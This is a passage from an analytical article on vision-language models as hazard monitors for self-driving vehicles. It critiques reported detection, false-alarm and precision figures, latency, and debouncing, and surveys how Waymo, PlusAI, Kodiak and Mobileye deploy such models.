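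### The most accurate version missed nearly nine hazards in ten

The video came from practice material for the hazard test that UK learner drivers take. The model received five frames from each five-second window and answered "Anomaly", "Normal" or "Unknown". The paper mentions 224 clips, but its counts add up to 246 windows (66 anomalous and 180 normal). The false-alarm rates below are calculated from those counts.

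| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16-bit) | 77.3% (51 of 66) | 46.7% (84 of 180) | 37.8% | 59.8% |
| INT8 (8-bit) | 75.8% (50 of 66) | 45.0% (81 of 180) | 38.2% | 60.6% |
| NF4 (4-bit) | 10.6% (7 of 66) | 10.0% (18 of 180) | 28.0% | 68.7% |
| Always answering "normal" | 0% | 0% | no alarms | 73.2% |

NF4 has the highest accuracy of the three versions because it rarely raised an alarm and most windows were normal. Labelling every window normal would have been correct for 180 of the 246 windows, or 73 per cent, a higher accuracy than any of the three versions achieved.

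Runwal and colleagues describe NF4's result as a collapse in recall and rule the format out for video. The false-alarm rate shows a worse problem than too few alarms, since NF4 flagged normal windows about as often as anomalous ones. Its alarms therefore gave almost no information about whether a hazard was present. On still images, NF4 had done about as well as the 8-bit version with the same detailed prompt, so a developer who tested only on stills would not have found the fault.

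BF16 did respond to hazards, but it also flagged nearly half of the normal windows. Its balanced accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Precision borrowed from the test set

In the still-image test, the 4-bit version with the detailed prompt caught 47 per cent of the damaged roads at a precision of 82.8 per cent. Flagging images at random would have given a precision of about 79 per cent, the share of images that showed damage.

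Precision can be recalculated for a different mix of cases. If π is the share of cases that are anomalous, R the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If anomalies made up 27 per cent of the still-image test set, as they do in the video test set, the still-image version's precision would fall to 31 per cent. If the video test set had the still-image set's share of anomalies, the BF16 video version's precision would rise from 38 to 86 per cent. Most of the apparent difference in precision between the two experiments therefore comes from the different shares of anomalies in their test sets.

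The still images are also flawed because the damaged roads came from one collection and the clean ones from another, with different cameras. Runwal and colleagues trained an older detector on these collections, and it separated them almost perfectly. They attribute this mainly to the difference in how the images were taken. The experiment also provides little evidence about semantic anomalies, because cracks and potholes are very different from anomalies such as traffic lights on a truck.

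### Two targets and no version that meets both

Runwal and colleagues also carried out a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard grades risks from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements.

| Failure | Grade | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The observer triggers the fail-safe system needlessly | B | Precision of at least 80% |
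| The observer misses a hazard | D | Detection rate of at least 90%, plus another means of detection |
| The answer comes too late | B | At most 1 second per answer |

They combine results from two models when they report that the system meets the precision target and is 13 points short of the detection target. The 4-bit model on still images has a precision of 82.8 per cent but is 43 points short on detection. The 16-bit model on video has a detection rate of 77.3 per cent but is 42 points short on precision.

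Seven configurations gave machine-readable answers. Three met the precision target, all on still images, and the best detected 47 per cent of the damaged roads. None reached a detection rate of 90 per cent.

A precision target is also incomplete unless it states how common hazards are. Rearranging the formula above gives the highest false-alarm rate that a target allows:

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

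To achieve 80 per cent precision while detecting 90 per cent of hazards, a monitor could have a false-alarm rate (F) of at most 8 per cent on the video test's mix of hazardous and normal windows. BF16's rate was 47 per cent. If only one window in a thousand contained a hazard, F could be at most 0.02 per cent, or about one false alarm in 4,400 normal windows.

Runwal and colleagues plan to close the gap by adjusting the alarm threshold, combining scores from several frames and fine-tuning the model on 2,000 to 5,000 labelled frames. They write that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it meets the detection target.

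One experiment gives reason to test fine-tuned driving models on the road. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model called LTF for their test car using 2,667 local samples. Its errors on recorded data fell, and neither of their two offline monitors gave a warning. The original model had completed all five trips on a 143-metre route, but the fine-tuned model drifted out of its lane on both of its trips.

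### A desktop card and a car's computer

An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts. A robot is more likely to carry something like Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, which is rated at 130. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* compares the two for a model that steers a rover. The lunar-docking study (2026) estimates the shortest possible time per call as

T = Σ max(operations / computing speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth),

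summed over the blocks of the model. Each block takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic or fetching the data. The estimate was 108 milliseconds for the RTX 5090 and 340 for the Thor. The Thor's computing speed is slightly higher, but its memory bandwidth is less than a sixth of the desktop card's, so it spends most of the time waiting for data. Real delays are longer, with a measured median of 225 milliseconds on the RTX 5090.

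Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, saved little time on the desktop card but could save much more on a computer limited by its memory. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to use a 4-bit format on such hardware, which Runwal and colleagues did not test.

Older vehicle hardware is slower still. *ParkSense* (2026) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter VLM with 4-bit weights on an Nvidia Orin takes 6 to 12 seconds to process one image and write 150 tokens. Encoding the image takes 2 to 4 of those seconds, so by these estimates even a one-word answer would miss the one-second target.

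Developers can make large models much faster by optimizing the whole system. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut a driving model's delay by a factor of 4.7, to 151 milliseconds, on a workstation card and made the model four times faster on the Thor. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a delay of 99 milliseconds, also on a workstation card, for an Nvidia model that explains its driving decisions, and describes road tests in city traffic. Both models plan the car's path, and these speeds don't show how well either would work as a monitor.

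The strongest general models remain slow. In *DrivingBench* (2026), current models drove a real Toyota Corolla by sending it commands. The median time a model took to issue a movement command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. The car typically travelled about 4 metres between the camera taking a picture and Astra issuing a command based on it.

### Delays outside the model

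Published times per call usually leave out the cameras and the rest of the software. Huang and colleagues measured the difference in a full-size car with the same type of graphics card as their laboratory. For three of the five models they compared, the time per call in the car differed from the laboratory figure by more than 10 per cent. With the car's other software running, three of the five exceeded the 1.2-second deadline.

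They also measured the time from reading the camera to finishing a plan. For a model called DriveVA, this took 1.50 seconds, of which the model call took 1.03. Most of the rest was spent converting and compressing images and passing data between programs. By the time the car was using a plan, the image it was based on was typically 2.26 seconds old.

If the observer had the same overhead of about 0.46 seconds, its half-second call would take nearly a second in total. A hazard that appeared just after a check began might not be captured until the next check, half a second later. At 40 mph, the car would travel about 26 metres between the hazard's appearance and the verdict, and the fail-safe system would still have to act. The observer would meet the one-second target only if the delay were measured from when it takes its images.

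The effect of a delay depends on the speed and the route. Huang and colleagues deliberately delayed LTF's plans while the car drove at up to 4 metres per second (9 mph). The car finished all three trips with one extra second of delay, but a safety driver had to take over on both trips with two extra seconds.

### False alarms by the hour

With r checks a second and a false-alarm rate of F per check, the expected number of false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving is

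3,600 × r × F.

At two checks a second, the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that many embedding detectors aimed for would produce 360 false alarms an hour. BF16's rate of 47 per cent would produce 3,360, nearly one a second. To average one false alarm an hour, a monitor would need a rate of 0.014 per cent.

Runwal and colleagues propose debouncing, which means the observer should act only after several positive answers in a row. If errors at successive checks were independent, the chance of n false flags in a row would be Fⁿ. Debouncing also makes detection harder, because the monitor must flag a real hazard n times in a row. The last column gives the chance that n particular checks all flag the hazard, using BF16's detection rate.

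| Flags required in a row | False alarms per hour, F = 5% | False alarms per hour, F = 47% | Hazard flagged at all n checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 3,360 | 77% |
| 2 | 18 | 1,568 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 732 | 46% |

Requiring three flags in a row would make a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate almost tolerable, but it would not make BF16 usable. A hazard that stays in view gives the monitor more chances to produce three in a row, but three flags take at least a second longer than one, and a car at 40 mph covers 18 metres in a second.

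These figures are too optimistic because errors tend to persist. If the model mistakes a house for an obstacle, it may do so again half a second later, when the house is still in view. In the video test, successive windows started two seconds apart and so shared three of their five frames. At two checks a second, they would share 90 per cent of their footage. If the car stops because of a false alarm, the scene barely changes, so the model may keep making the same mistake.

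Suppose 5 per cent of normal checks still produce false flags, but each false flag has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. False flags then come in about 36 runs an hour, with an average of ten flags per run. Requiring three flags in a row removes only the runs that end after one or two. The vehicle would still have about 29 separate false alarms an hour, compared with 0.9 if errors were independent.

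The designer can measure this persistence on ordinary footage from the vehicle's routes. A laser scanner may help more with the later checks than reanalyzing the same camera images.

### What a small test can establish

The language model in the 2023 driving test caught 46 of 50 anomalies, and 50 cases leave a wide margin. For an observed share p̂ of n independent cases, the Wilson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

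(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For 46 of 50, this runs from about 0.81 to 0.97. The same result is therefore compatible with a monitor that misses one anomaly in five and with one that misses one in thirty.

BF16's score of 51 out of 66 gives an interval of 66 to 86 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent target. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the cases in each set were not fully independent. The simulated anomalies were variations on three themes, and the video windows may have come from overlapping parts of the same clips.

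Rare false alarms take even longer to measure. If a monitor runs for H hours without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently, the true rate is below about 3/H an hour with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours therefore takes about 300 hours of driving without any. The 2023 test included only 13 minutes without an anomaly in view, so even a result of no false alarms would have shown only that the rate was below about 14 an hour.

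Operators with large fleets collect 300 hours of driving quickly, but finding enough hazards is harder, especially hazards unlike those they have already used to improve the system.

### What Waymo runs

The fullest account of a VLM in a commercial driverless service is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes a large model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, laser-scanner and radar data. The slow part, called the Driving VLM, uses camera images to interpret rare and complicated scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data.

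The company gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a system that checks only for free space could drive past. The VLM can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or choose another route.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models with a similar structure to reproduce what it does, a process called distillation. The post does not show how much of the large model's knowledge of rare scenes the smaller ones retain. They could perform worse in unusual cases and still have high average performance, because such cases barely affect the average.

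Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that VLMs are "too slow for real-time control" and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. It calls the VLM's contributions "hints". A separate onboard validation layer checks each path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

Unlike the observer, Waymo's VLM feeds information into the driving system, and a different component can veto the planned path. A veto based on physics and traffic law would catch a path that leads into another car. It might not catch one that leads past a burning vehicle through an empty lane, so the outcome there depends largely on whether the driving system acts on the VLM's information.

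All of this has to fit in the vehicle. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a liquid-cooled computer with two halves, each able to take over if the other fails. Its custom chips can do more than 1,000 trillion operations a second, and the company reports that the system makes driving decisions within milliseconds. The post does not give how much of the computer the VLM uses or how long the VLM takes to produce a hint.

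### Trucks and driver assistance

PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, has described a system closer to the observer. *How SuperDrive's Vision-Language Model Tackles the Unexpected* (Ganguli, 2025) describes a small VLM called Reasoning that monitors the road for unfamiliar or ambiguous scenes at one to two frames a second. It may suggest slowing down or changing lanes, for example when a traffic officer waves vehicles around an accident. A faster model turns the suggestion into a path, and a third component checks the path before the truck follows it.

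Ganguli considers this rate sufficient because the truck's sensors reach up to a kilometre ahead. At 65 mph, a truck takes about 34 seconds to cover that distance, enough for dozens of checks. This reasoning applies to cones or a warning sign on an open highway, but not to a fire hose around a corner. A small object a kilometre away may also cover too few pixels for the VLM to recognise. The company was aiming for commercial operation in 2027. It describes testing the VLM on recorded drives and in the background, where its output cannot affect the truck.

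Kodiak, another truck company, uses a VLM more like a fast detector. In its undated post *LLMs Take the Wheel*, Kodiak explains that in every cycle the truck compares its camera images with short text prompts such as "emergency vehicles" and "person close to the camera". This method needs no examples of each hazard, but someone must still think of each prompt, much as designers had to write the vocabulary for the 2023 monitor.

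Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, keeps its VLM further from safety decisions than Runwal and colleagues would. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a fast system that handles reflexes and safety, and a slow one reserved for decisions that require an understanding of the scene but "don't affect safety". The VLM gives guidance to the planning software but does not output a path.

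That division is easier to defend at today's error rates, because a false hint may cause only a detour. But it is hard to maintain for semantic anomalies, because safety sometimes depends on understanding the scene, as in deciding whether to drive past a burning vehicle.

In *LAMBDA* (May 2024), Arbabi, Yao and colleagues described a language model that already ran on the computers in Nuro's vehicles and answered questions about the road in real time. They presented this as a step towards using the model's reasoning in driving decisions.

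### No public detection rates

None of these companies' accounts includes a detection or false-alarm rate for its VLM, and no such figures from commercial service appear to be public. The accounts show that companies are running VLMs on vehicles or preparing to, but the companies chose the examples, so the examples cannot show how often the models fail.

In September 2026, after 270 million autonomous miles, Waymo (2026) reported that its service had 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures are good evidence that the complete system is safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, but they do not measure what the VLM adds, because the same cars also have laser scanners, radar, maps and a validation layer. Crash figures also omit serious harm that a car may cause without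 crashing, for example by blocking an ambulance.

Incident reports, by contrast, describe failures, such as the flooded road and the school buses, but omit the times when a car handled a similar scene correctly. In July 2026, NHTSA gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions for their cars' behaviour at emergency scenes (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). To calculate a detection rate from such incidents, the regulator would also need to know how many emergency scenes the cars encountered.

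The US has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

Operators could measure the rates of false alarms and missed hazards with the background tests they already run. False alarms are fairly easy to count because a person can review each flag. Missed hazards are harder to count because they leave no flag, and at two checks a second each vehicle produces 7,200 verdicts an hour, nearly all of them "normal". To find them, reviewers would have to search a random sample of the "normal" verdicts or use another source, such as emergency-service records.
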